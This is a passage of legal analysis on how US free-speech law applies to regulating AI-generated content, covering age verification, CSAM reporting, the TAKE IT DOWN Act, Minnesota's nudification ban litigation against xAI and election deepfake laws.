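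Thomas answered that those laws were bans. The 1998 federal law in *Ashcroft* let a website escape conviction by checking ages, but prosecutors could still bring charges and make the site prove its defense at trial. That distinction seems thin, since a site that checked ages would have had a complete defense. Kagan appears to have the better reading of the precedents, and Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* also calls the majority's two main holdings hard to reconcile. FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* objects to the new idea of "partially protected speech". But Kagan also thought that Texas might well satisfy strict scrutiny if no other method protected children as well while burdening adults less. She disagreed with the majority about what the state had to prove, and six justices have now settled that question.

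### How much of *Paxton* applies to a chatbot?

A website that mostly generates pornography on request could clearly face a law like Texas's, but the one-third threshold would be awkward to apply. Unlike a video site, a generator has no stock of films to count, only what users have requested so far. A court could count past outputs, but then the site's legal status might change with what its users request. A general chatbot would almost certainly fall below the threshold.

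Supporters of regulation can draw a broader argument from *Paxton*. If the power to forbid CSAM, fraud and threats includes the ordinary means of enforcing those bans, a state could argue that requiring a filter on an AI model is one of those means. The burden on a novelist whose request the filter wrongly refuses would then be incidental, so the state would need to satisfy only intermediate scrutiny.

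This argument is weak because a filter, unlike an age check, blocks content for everyone. An adult who shows his license can see everything on the site, but the novelist cannot get past the filter whatever she proves about herself, so for her it is a ban. Thomas limited his reasoning to speech that is protected for some people and not for others. He conceded that a burden on fully protected speech gets the same scrutiny as a ban, and a threat in a novel is fully protected. He also relied on the long, unchallenged practice of checking ages in shops, but there is no comparable tradition of requiring the makers of typewriters or word processors to control what customers write with them.

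*Paxton* would give more support to a state law requiring providers to compare uploaded pictures with a list of known CSAM, because that material is unprotected for everyone and the method rarely stops a lawful picture. The case does not directly support mandatory warnings. Texas had also required pornographic sites to display statements about health risks, but the trial judge blocked that requirement. Nobody appealed that part to the Supreme Court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*.

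Most lower courts have been reluctant to extend *Paxton* beyond sexual material. In December 2025, a federal judge permanently blocked Louisiana's age checks for social media, finding that the state had not tailored them narrowly enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Social Media Age Gate Law Hit by Permanent Injunction* (2025). Four months earlier, the Supreme Court had let Mississippi enforce a similar law while a lawsuit continued. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025) reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh considered the law probably unconstitutional but wrote that the platforms had not shown enough immediate harm.

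In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered age estimation in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. California wants to require online businesses either to estimate which users are children or to give everyone the privacy settings meant for children. Tech Policy Press' *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* quotes the court's remark that a business that declines to estimate ages "may publish any content they would like". The age check was meant to protect data, not to restrict what anyone could see, so an AI provider would find it hard to challenge a similar rule as censorship.

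Texas has had more success in the Fifth Circuit. Its App Store Accountability Act makes app stores verify every user's age and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, including a chatbot. A trial judge blocked the law, comparing it to making every bookstore check ages at the door. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit's *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026) let it take effect during the appeal. The judges reasoned mainly that an app listing is commercial speech, because it proposes a transaction, and that users give their data in exchange for "free" apps. They cited the earlier *Paxton* decision chiefly for the wording of intermediate scrutiny. Justice Alito declined to intervene on July 6, according to Associated Press' *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing law requiring age verification* (2026). The Fifth Circuit's order is preliminary, but it may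 matter more to AI companies than the earlier *Paxton* does, because it treats access to a product as commerce even when the product consists of speech.

A month later another Fifth Circuit panel considered a Texas law with both an age check and a filter. The age check applied to any digital service, not only social media, if more than one-third of its material was obscene or harmful to minors. The filter rule had no such threshold. It applied to social media services and required those services to develop a strategy to keep known minors from seeing content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide, eating disorders, substance abuse, bullying and several other things. Judge Dana Douglas (2026), in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, wrote that the Supreme Court's decision ruled out the challenge to the age check, but that the filter was invalid under Section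 230, a 1996 federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post.

Douglas didn't decide the First Amendment question, so her ruling may not help AI providers. Section 230 covers information that someone else provided, and a model's answer probably doesn't qualify, because the provider's own system composes it. A similar filter law for chatbots would then force courts to decide that question. In the Texas case, a YouTube executive testified that the only way to avoid the penalties would be to hide from known minors everything that mentions self-harm, which suggests how companies would respond to such a law. The court also held that students, an advertising agency and a man who posts about his bipolar disorder could not challenge the filter, since nobody could be sure which posts a platform would remove. Chatbot users would have the same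 difficulty challenging a filter.

### Reporting what a company has found

Meta reported Steven Anderegg to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. According to the opinion, as reproduced by Law.co, Meta thought one picture looked computer-generated, and the sender had explained to a boy how he prompted the image model.

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, requires an online service to report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) when it gains actual knowledge of facts that point to an apparent violation of listed laws on child sexual exploitation. The service must report as soon as reasonably possible and preserve the material for a year. Since 2024 the list has also included child sex trafficking and enticing a minor into sex. A service that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000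 for a first violation if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or $600,000 if it has fewer. The duty covers realistic AI images because they fall within the 2003 definition of child pornography. The list omits section 1466A, the obscenity offense, so the statute doesn't by itself require a company to report an obscene cartoon.

The statute expressly does not require a company to monitor its users, read their messages or search for CSAM. This limit protects later prosecutions. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and its private agents, but not searches that a company makes for its own reasons. If Congress ordered companies to scan everything, a defendant could argue that they were searching his messages for the police without a warrant, and ask the judge to exclude the pictures. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), the Eighth Circuit rejected that argument against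 AOL, because a duty to report doesn't by itself turn a company that searches voluntarily into a government agent.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one picture attached to an email, and AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC. An analyst there opened it and looked at three other attachments that AOL had not examined. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was part of the government or its agent and had carried out a search. A law that required AI providers to inspect every conversation could make convictions harder to obtain, because courts could treat the providers' searches as government searches too. The risk is probably smaller when a provider checks its own outputs than when it searches users' prompts and uploaded pictures, but no appeals court has ruled on that distinction for AI.

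The reporting duty also fits *Smith v. California*, since it depends on what a company knows and doesn't punish the company for material nobody noticed. It takes little away from lawful users, but a company can avoid it by not looking for illegal material. A company that releases a model for people to run on their own computers has even less to report, because it never sees the outputs. Anderegg allegedly made his pictures on a laptop, and the report came from the service he used to send one.

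### Intimate images without a category

The Supreme Court has never held that nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude pictures of an identifiable person published without that person's consent, falls outside the First Amendment. The CSAM category doesn't cover adults, and an ordinary nude photograph usually isn't obscene. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) examines obscenity, hate speech and fighting words and concludes that none comfortably covers AI-generated sexual images. On that view, the images remain protected despite the harm they do.

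State courts have upheld laws against such publication anyway. Michael Casillas used his former girlfriend's passwords to get into her online accounts, where he found a video of her having sex with another man. He threatened to release it, and she later learned that someone had sent it to 44 people and posted it online. Prosecutors charged him under a Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images. Casillas argued that the law was overbroad, and an intermediate appeals court agreed.

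In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's highest court reversed that ruling. It assumed that strict scrutiny applied and held that the statute passed. It declined to treat the images as obscenity or to recognize a new unprotected category for invasions of privacy. The court found that the state had a compelling interest in preventing a harm that can cause victims to lose their jobs and lead some to consider suicide. It also found the statute narrow, because it covered only intentional dissemination of sexual images of an identifiable person, by someone who knew or should have known that the person shown didn't consent and had expected privacy. The statute exempted pictures taken in public or for commercial purposes, reports of crimes, and images that served a lawful public purpose.

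Courts in Vermont and Indiana have also upheld such laws under strict scrutiny. The Illinois Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny in *People v. Austin* (2019), reasoning that the state's law protected privacy and did not target a message. These cases matter for AI regulation because they show that a law can be upheld even if the speech it restricts is outside the unprotected categories, but that it needs substantial limits.

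All of these cases concerned real pictures, and the courts relied heavily on privacy. A fake reveals nothing true about anyone's body. Its harm is closer to that of libel, but the humiliation remains even if viewers know the picture is false. The Eighth Circuit's decision in *Anderson*, on the picture of a man's half-sister, suggests that a ban aimed at this harm can survive strict scrutiny when the victim is a child. A court would probably uphold a ban that protected adults too, at least when the picture is realistic and the publisher means to hurt someone. It would be less likely to uphold one that covered a crude cartoon of a naked politician.

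### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The law makes "knowingly publishing" nonconsensual intimate images a federal crime, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). A synthetic image counts as a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from an authentic picture of the person depicted.

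When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. If the image is authentic, they must also show that the victim had a reasonable expectation of privacy when it was made. Publishers face up to two years in prison, or up to three if the victim is a minor. The act also punishes people who try to frighten or extort someone by threatening to publish such images.

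These limits resemble those in *Casillas*, and the crimes seem likely to survive for the same reasons. The crimes cover the person who publishes the picture. A user who makes a fake and keeps it to himself has not published it, and neither, in the ordinary sense, has the company whose model made it. Minnesota has since tried to close that gap with a law aimed at the tools used to make the fakes.

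The first reported conviction under the act came in April 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, along with cyberstalking and an older offense involving obscene images of children. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from NCOSE, an advocacy group that campaigned for the law, also reports the first seizures of internet domains under it. Seizing a domain is blunter than prosecuting a publisher because it also takes any lawful material on the site offline.

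### Forty-eight hours

The act's removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026. It covers services open to the public that mainly provide a forum for users' content, or that regularly publish or make available nonconsensual intimate images, according to the National Law Review. A person shown in an image, or someone acting for her, can send a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies. Each violation can cost $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

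The FTC enforces this duty. It sent reminders to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and others shortly before the deadline, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms number each request and tell victims its status. The agency has opened a website for complaints.

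The FTC then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It warned the companies that they appear to lack a process for requesting removal, but did not accuse them of breaking the law by making the pictures. In its template for the letters, the FTC says it has reason to believe that each service is a "covered platform", which is a plausible reading where a site hosts or displays what it makes. But removal on request does little for a woman who doesn't know that a stranger has made a picture of her, or whose picture exists only on his phone.

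Critics of the removal duty worry mostly that platforms will take down lawful pictures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued while the bill was pending that 48 hours leaves platforms too little time to check a claim, so many will remove whatever anyone complains about. The act protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith, but it doesn't require the platform to hear from the person who posted it. It also sets no special penalty for false requests. Although the crimes exclude matters of public concern, the removal duty has no such exception. A congressman who sent a lewd photograph to a constituent could ask a platform to remove it from a news story that she shared. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he was going to use the bill "for myself, too".

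The penalties reinforce this worry. Suppose that removing a lawful picture costs a platform $1 in lost business, and that leaving up an unlawful one always costs it the full $53,088. The platform would then save money on average by removing a picture whenever the chance that the request was valid exceeded about 1 in 53,000. Real incentives are weaker, because the act penalizes only a failure to comply reasonably and the FTC won't pursue every mistake. But the platform still has much more to lose by keeping a picture than by deleting it.

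Supporters reply that delay causes most of the damage. People can copy an intimate image thousands of times while a court considers it, and many victims can't afford a lawyer or don't know who posted it. Before the act, many victims had to rely on copyright, which covered pictures they had taken of themselves but not fakes or pictures taken by someone else. The duty covers a narrow class of images and begins only after a named person has signed a request. FTC (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying "in the age of AI, anyone can be targeted".

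Supporters have a strong case for removing pictures quickly, and most requests are probably genuine. But quick removal doesn't require leaving a person whose lawful picture disappears with no way to get it back. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which has spent years campaigning against this abuse, supported criminal penalties but warned that people could misuse the removal provision. Congress could let a platform remove the picture at once, notify the person who posted it and restore it if that person showed that it was lawful. It could also make the exception for matters of public concern apply to removal. The duty is easier to defend than the ordinance in *Smith* because the platform knows about the request, but the request is an accusation, and no judge reviews it before the platform removes the picture.

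The duty works best for AI providers that also host what their models make, for example in a public gallery, because the company can find a particular picture there and delete it. Deleting the picture doesn't prevent the model from making a similar one for the next user.

### Testing a model without breaking the law

An AI company risks breaking the law if it tests whether its image model can produce CSAM by prompting the model for it. If the model complies, the employee who typed the prompt may have produced and possessed contraband. Federal law has no general exception for research. A person charged with possession has a defense if he had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but a useful test might involve thousands. The company could argue that the images show no real child, though it might be unable to prove this if an image resembles one.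 Obscenity law would still apply, and *Stanley*, which protects possessing obscene material at home, wouldn't help a company.

Developers therefore test indirectly. They can check separately whether a model will draw naked adults and whether it will draw clothed children, and infer that a model able to do both might combine them. They can also count refusals without letting the model finish a picture. These methods may miss the failure that matters, a disguised request that gets past the refusals. Researchers who check training data also work indirectly. When researchers at Stanford looked for abuse images in a major dataset in 2023, they used digital fingerprints and had a Canadian child-protection organization confirm the matches.

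Companies can test for fake nudes of adults more freely than for CSAM, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publication, not possession. The Act also exempts good-faith disclosures for legitimate scientific purposes. For CSAM, existing federal protections mostly cover companies that report what they find. Section 2258B limits lawsuits and charges over reporting and preserving the material. Since 2024, companies may also keep reported material for longer than a year to combat child exploitation, but neither rule permits anyone to generate new images.

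The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill that Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in 2025, would have a federal standards agency write voluntary practices for screening training data and would limit the liability of developers who follow them. Developers could then search a dataset with less legal risk, but they would still need separate permission to test what the finished model can do.

The British government went further in November 2025, when it proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate CSAM and other illegal sexual images. Testers would have to meet conditions on how they handle what they produce.

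An American version would raise few First Amendment problems, since it would lift a restriction on testers. There are practical objections, however. Offenders might claim to be researchers, and a company's collection of test images could leak. Some people also object that testing a model trained on abuse photographs would exploit the same children again. Requiring advance authorization would answer the first objection, because a defendant either has it or doesn't, and deleting images immediately would reduce the risk of leaks. The third objection is harder to answer, but it applies more strongly to the public's use of an untested model. Without some such protection, a law requiring providers to prevent CSAM would penalize them for failures that another law discourages them from looking for.

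## Can a state ban an AI tool for what its users make?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover fake nudes that nobody publishes. In 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban the software that makes them, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and the image generator Grok Imagine, sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, to block the law. In *X.AI v. Ellison*, a court must consider whether a state may ban a tool because some of what people make with it is unprotected speech.

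Three women testified in February for Minnesota's bill to ban AI nudification, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A man they all knew and trusted had made realistic sexual images of them. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and had also made images of more than 80 other women. When she goes out to dinner, she wonders who in the room has seen the images of her. The House passed the bill 132–1 and the Senate passed it 65–0, according to the Minnesota House's *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

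### What the law prohibits

Governor Tim Walz signed House File 1606 on May 7, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or similar service from letting a user "access, download, or use" the service to "nudify" a picture. To nudify means to alter or generate a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original didn't show. The definition covers only pictures so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person.

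The law's reach depends heavily on what counts as an intimate part. An earlier Senate version, Minnesota Legislature's *SF1119 as introduced* (2025), used the definition in the state's law on civil suits over sexual deepfakes, which covers the genitals, pubic area, anus and female nipples. The final law uses the definition in the state's sexual assault statutes, which also covers buttocks, groins, inner thighs and breasts of either sex. That broader definition makes sense for unwanted touching, but when applied to pictures it may cover ordinary beach photos.

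*Act Summary Chapter 72* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026) describes an exception for services that require a human creator to apply substantial technological or artistic skill while directing the output. The maker of traditional editing software does not break the law if an illustrator uses it to paint a naked body onto a photograph, however convincing the picture is.

Victims can sue an operator for damages, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each violation. xAI calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*. That figure assumes the maximum penalty for every image, but courts could impose less.

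### xAI's objections

xAI does not defend fake nudes of people who never agreed to them. Its own rules forbid them, and the company says it has banned users who broke those rules and has even sued some. It also concedes that Minnesota may try to stop people from spreading such images. It objects to how much the law covers and to how the law assigns blame.

The company argues that the law is content-based because whether an edit is legal depends on what the finished picture shows. It also argues that the law is overbroad, citing a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman, pictures of people in swimwear, and edits of adults' own photographs made with their consent. The law makes no exception for pictures with political, journalistic, artistic or medical value, whereas the Minnesota statute upheld in *Casillas* exempted images that served a lawful public purpose.

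xAI also objects that the law doesn't require any mental state. An operator can forbid nudification, enforce that rule and still owe a penalty because one user found a way around it. Finally, xAI says the state has narrower means available, namely the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Minnesota's own law against spreading sexual deepfakes.

The US Justice Department filed a statement on August 18. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but argued that the law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Neither point shows that the law violates the First Amendment, since states may often go further than Congress.

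### A tool or a picture?

Minnesota first answered that xAI had no right to bring these objections. Its Attorney General's Office argued that the company itself says nothing when a user makes a picture, and that it can't speak for users whom it bans and sues for nudification. The argument about users works for those who want to undress a stranger, but not for a user who wants the shirtless politician, because xAI would let him make that picture if the law did not threaten the company with a penalty. In *Munson*, one of the charity cases, the Supreme Court let a professional fundraiser assert the speech rights of charities for much the same reason.

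Second, the state argued that the law regulates a tool, not what anyone says with it. It relied on *Green v. Department of Justice*, a 2024 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., about a ban on devices that break the digital locks on films and music. The court compared selling such devices to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores, which has nothing to do with reading the books. The plaintiffs gave the hypothetical example of a teacher who needed to copy part of a DVD for a lesson, and the court answered that she could play the disc and fast-forward.

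The comparison fails because the two laws define the forbidden function differently. A device that breaks the digital lock on a disc violates federal law whatever the disc holds. Under HF 1606, the same editing feature is lawful when it adds a hat and unlawful when it removes a shirt, so someone has to look at the picture to tell whether an operator has broken the law. Minnesota's own lawyers described the law as aimed at "images and videos that weaponize nudity", which sounds like a description of content.

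Minnesota also cited decisions that let cities regulate nude dancing because of the crime clubs attract. Courts treated those rules as content-neutral because they aimed at side effects rather than the erotic message. But the harm Guistolise described comes directly from what the pictures show. A judge following *Chiles* would probably reject the state's label, find HF 1606 content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

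### Do the unprotected pictures justify banning the others?

Minnesota argued that the law would be valid even then, partly because much of what it covers is unprotected speech. The state listed child pornography, obscenity and nonconsensual sexual images, citing *Ferber*, *Miller* and *Casillas*.

Only *Miller* fully supports that claim. *Ferber* concerned films of real abuse, while HF 1606 mostly concerns altered pictures of people who were dressed. *Casillas* and *Anderson* (an Eighth Circuit decision that binds federal judges in Minnesota) upheld bans on sharing sexual images under strict scrutiny, without treating the images as unprotected. The state can therefore probably punish the distribution of most of these images, but for many of them it has to justify the restriction rather than point to an unprotected category.

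Even if every example on the state's list were unprotected, *Ashcroft* would still be an obstacle to banning the lawful pictures along with them. The state's case is weakest in justifying that wider ban, which its lawyers tried to defend in several ways.

One argument was that the law exempts satire, because a reasonable person wouldn't take it for fact. That exemption covers a politician's head on a cartoon bodybuilder. It is less clear whether it covers a photorealistic picture of him without a shirt, since viewers may know that the scene is invented and still believe that the chest is his.

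Another argument was that people remain free to make the same picture by other means. A satirist can use Photoshop, and an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. But the satirist may not know how to use Photoshop, which now has AI features too. And a woman who uploads her picture to a shop's website to see how a bikini would look on her can't photograph herself in a bikini she doesn't own. Minnesota conceded that the law covers an image in which software shows a fully dressed person in a Speedo, because the person didn't choose to present herself that way. The shopper did choose to, but the law makes no exception for her consent.

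The state's better argument was that the ban is precise. An xAI employee had declared that the company could switch off nudification selectively, and it did so for Minnesota users once the law took effect. Photo restoration and coloring pages weren't affected. That makes HF 1606 much narrower than Pennsylvania's blocking orders, which took down entire websites. However, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) also reports that xAI's moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota rose by more than 10 percent. Since xAI's rules already prohibited nudifying real people, either its earlier safeguards had let many such requests through or the law made it refuse requests that its rules allowed. The state would prefer the first explanation and xAI the second, but the figure is consistent with both.

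xAI has a problem of proof here. It brought a facial challenge, so under *Moody* it has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its valid ones. It described a few lawful pictures but gave no numbers. Minnesota compared this with xAI's own statement that it had made more than 70,000 reports to the national CSAM clearinghouse in 2026. Neither side counted the right thing. What matters is how many of the pictures *covered by HF 1606* are lawful. The state said that the great majority of nudified images are nonconsensual, but its evidence largely concerned sexual images, and the law also covers swimsuits and bare chests. If those are common, the majority could look quite different.

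### What the file-sharing case allows

Minnesota also argued that it has nobody else to pursue. It relied on *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), in which film studios and record companies sued two firms whose free file-sharing software had been used to copy enormous numbers of songs and films. The Supreme Court remarked that when so many people break the law with one product, suing its distributor may be "the only practical alternative". Minnesota's lawyers compared laws against spreading fake nudes to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

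The practical point is sound, but the Court adopted a narrower rule in *Grokster*. A distributor is liable if it offers a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps. The two firms had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that copyright suits had shut down, and their advertising revenue rose with use of the software. They had also made no effort to filter out copyrighted files. The Court treated this as further evidence of their aim, but added that a failure to filter would not be enough by itself for liability if the product had substantial lawful uses.

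Many nudification services would fail this test easily. An advocate for victims told Minnesota lawmakers that some advertise with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want". A case against xAI would be harder because its terms forbid the practice, although a plaintiff could point to Grok Imagine's "Spicy" mode, which SpaceX, xAI's parent company, listed as a risk when it prepared to sell shares. Under *Grokster*, a court would have to examine what the company said and did. HF 1606 makes that inquiry unnecessary, because a company that advertises this use and a company that tried to prevent it face the same maximum penalty.

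The case was also about copyright, and the Court did not decide whether a state could ban file-sharing software. The case supports targeting distributors, as Minnesota would, but does not support dropping the requirement of fault.

Minnesota defended that omission by arguing that xAI could not "play the proverbial ostrich", since the company plainly knew how often people misused its product. That might well prove knowledge or recklessness if the law required either. But the law also applies to a small company that knew of no misuse until its first user got past a filter. Like the bookseller in *Smith*, an operator facing up to $500,000 for each image has a strong reason to be overcautious, and may refuse any edit that shows skin.

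Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle this question. If courts require some mental state, Minnesota's legislature could probably fix the law with a few words, and the state's evidence against xAI would then matter more than it does now.

### The pictures nobody traces

xAI is on its weakest ground when it says that existing laws already do the job. Removal requests help only victims who know about an image, and a prosecutor has to identify someone whom the state can reach. A woman named Mallory Jones told an anti-violence organization that fake images of her had been on pornographic websites for more than seven months before she knew about them. According to testimony that Minnesota cited, more than half of victims don't know who made theirs.

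xAI's suits against its own users show what the company can add. It has account records that a victim lacks, so it may be able to find a man whom she could never name. But it can act only against users whom it catches, and a lawsuit comes after the picture exists.

Under strict scrutiny, an alternative defeats a law only if it would be about as effective. Laws against publication clearly aren't as effective for pictures that nobody traces, if preventing those pictures is itself a compelling interest. xAI disputes this. It accepts the state's interest in stopping people from spreading the images but says the interest in stopping people from creating them is different.

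Minnesota replied that the injury to a person's dignity occurs when the software makes the picture, and that the software "disseminates" it at that moment to the user who asked. The second claim seems strained, because the user already knows what he requested. The first is more persuasive, since many people would feel wronged to learn that a friend had made such a picture, even if he had shown it to nobody. Yet the law exempts the same picture when an illustrator makes it by hand, although it wrongs the person depicted just as much. The state's real concern with AI must therefore be how many people can now make these pictures and how quickly. A simpler reason to stop pictures from being made is that someone who has one can publish it in seconds, and nobody can reliably remove it from circulation afterward.

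A legislature could also punish the person who makes the picture. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), a senator's bill posted the day after Walz signed HF 1606, would make it a crime to nudify an image of another person. This would close the gap for people who make such images but never publish them, and it would burden far fewer lawful users than a ban on the tool, though it would not help anyone find the people who make them.

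xAI would have a better argument if it compared HF 1606 with a narrower law against tools. Minnesota could return to the 2025 definition of intimate parts, penalize operators who promote nudification or ignore known failures, and let adults edit pictures of themselves. An operator could check consent by matching the uploaded photograph to a live picture of the user. That would mean collecting people's faces, which has risks of its own, but it would protect the stranger in the photograph almost as well as a complete ban does.

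Minnesota's ban also has gaps. FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* reported at the time of the August hearing that some apps were still making explicit images. The state pointed out that offenders may be anonymous or abroad, but so may the people who run nudification apps. The state can most easily penalize large American companies that answer lawsuits, which are not necessarily the worst operators.

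### The rulings so far

xAI filed its complaint on July 27 and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31. In his U.S. District Court, District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), he noted that the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. He scheduled a hearing for August 19 on a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement until the end of the case.

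To get such an injunction, a company has to show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favor it. On September 4, Frank denied the request because xAI had delayed and had not shown irreparable harm. He added that the balance "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not discuss whether xAI would probably win, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks lawsuits against state AI laws.

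xAI appealed the same day. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction that lasts while it considers the appeal. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* describes the whole law as on hold, although xAI had asked Frank only to stop the state from enforcing it against xAI. The order consists of one sentence and gives no reasons.

The judges gave no reasons for granting the injunction, and their order sets no rule for other cases. They may doubt the law, since judges normally consider who is likely to win, or they may only have disagreed with Frank about the harm to xAI. They presumably thought xAI had shown some irreparable harm, because the Eighth Circuit held earlier in 2026, in *Maixner v. Eidsness*, that a free-speech claim doesn't by itself prove such harm.

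As of early December 2026, no decision on the appeal had appeared, and Minnesota's motion to dismiss the case was still on hold in the trial court. The appeal concerns only Frank's refusal to grant a preliminary injunction, so the Eighth Circuit could decide it on delay and irreparable harm alone and leave the First Amendment question to him.

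## What can governments do about harmful outputs that fit no category?

In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of smoke rising near the Pentagon spread online with false reports of an explosion. Mei recounts that US stock indexes fell sharply for six minutes, erasing an estimated $500 billion, and recovered once people learned the picture was fake. The picture didn't threaten or defame anyone. It would have been part of a fraud if its maker had used it to cheat investors, but not if the maker only wanted attention. Mei also describes AI videos of invented Black women stealing groceries and boasting about welfare payments. The Supreme Court upheld a law against libeling racial groups in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), but lawyers now treat that decision as an anomaly.

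Because the Court is reluctant to add categories, a government that wants to act against such outputs has to justify each law separately, which it can sometimes do. A federal statute punishes hoaxes about terrorist attacks and certain other crimes, and in *United States v. Keyser* (2012) the Ninth Circuit upheld its use against a man who had mailed packets of sugar labeled as anthrax. That lie frightens whoever opens the envelope and brings out emergency crews, while the harm from a lie about a politician is much harder to identify.

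### Election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a political satirist, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying it was parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and on September 17 signed two bills about election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

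One of the laws, AB 2839, banned realistic fakes that showed candidates saying or doing things they hadn't, if the fakes were reasonably likely to harm the candidates' reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in an election result. California compared these bans to defamation and fraud law. Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the comparison in *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025).

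A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe may well be defamatory. But defamation law protects reputations, whereas AB 2839 also protected a candidate's chances of winning. It required only that harm be likely, and it let anyone who received the video sue, even if it hadn't injured them. AB 2839 also didn't require a victim who had relied on the lie, as fraud does. A voter who sees a fake but votes as she had always intended hasn't relied on it.

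Mendez therefore applied strict scrutiny. He also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, since it punished only fakes that hurt a candidate. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, citing the imitation Biden calls in New Hampshire. Earlier that year, FIRE had called this interest hypothetical because no AI-generated media had materially affected an American election. The law failed because California hadn't shown that milder measures, such as fact-checking and public education, would not work. The state's expert had warned that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to correct. Mendez pointed to evidence that crowdsourced notes on social media were already helping, but such notes seem unlikely to appear in time to correct a video released the night before an election.

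AB 2839 allowed parody if it carried a disclaimer, but the required text would often have filled the screen. Mendez held that the requirement compelled satirists to speak and would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. The state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video. His injunction protects only the plaintiffs.

The other law, AB 2655, would have required social media platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez struck it down under Section 230 and did not decide the First Amendment question, Legal Newsline reported. California appealed, and X's law firm, Cahill, filed the company's answer in March 2026 (Cahill, 2026).

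Minnesota's deepfake law has fared better so far. It criminalizes spreading a realistic fake within 90 days before an election, without the consent of the person shown, to injure a candidate or influence the result. A state or local candidate who violates it forfeits the nomination or office. Kohls challenged the law with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted the Harris video from Musk's account.

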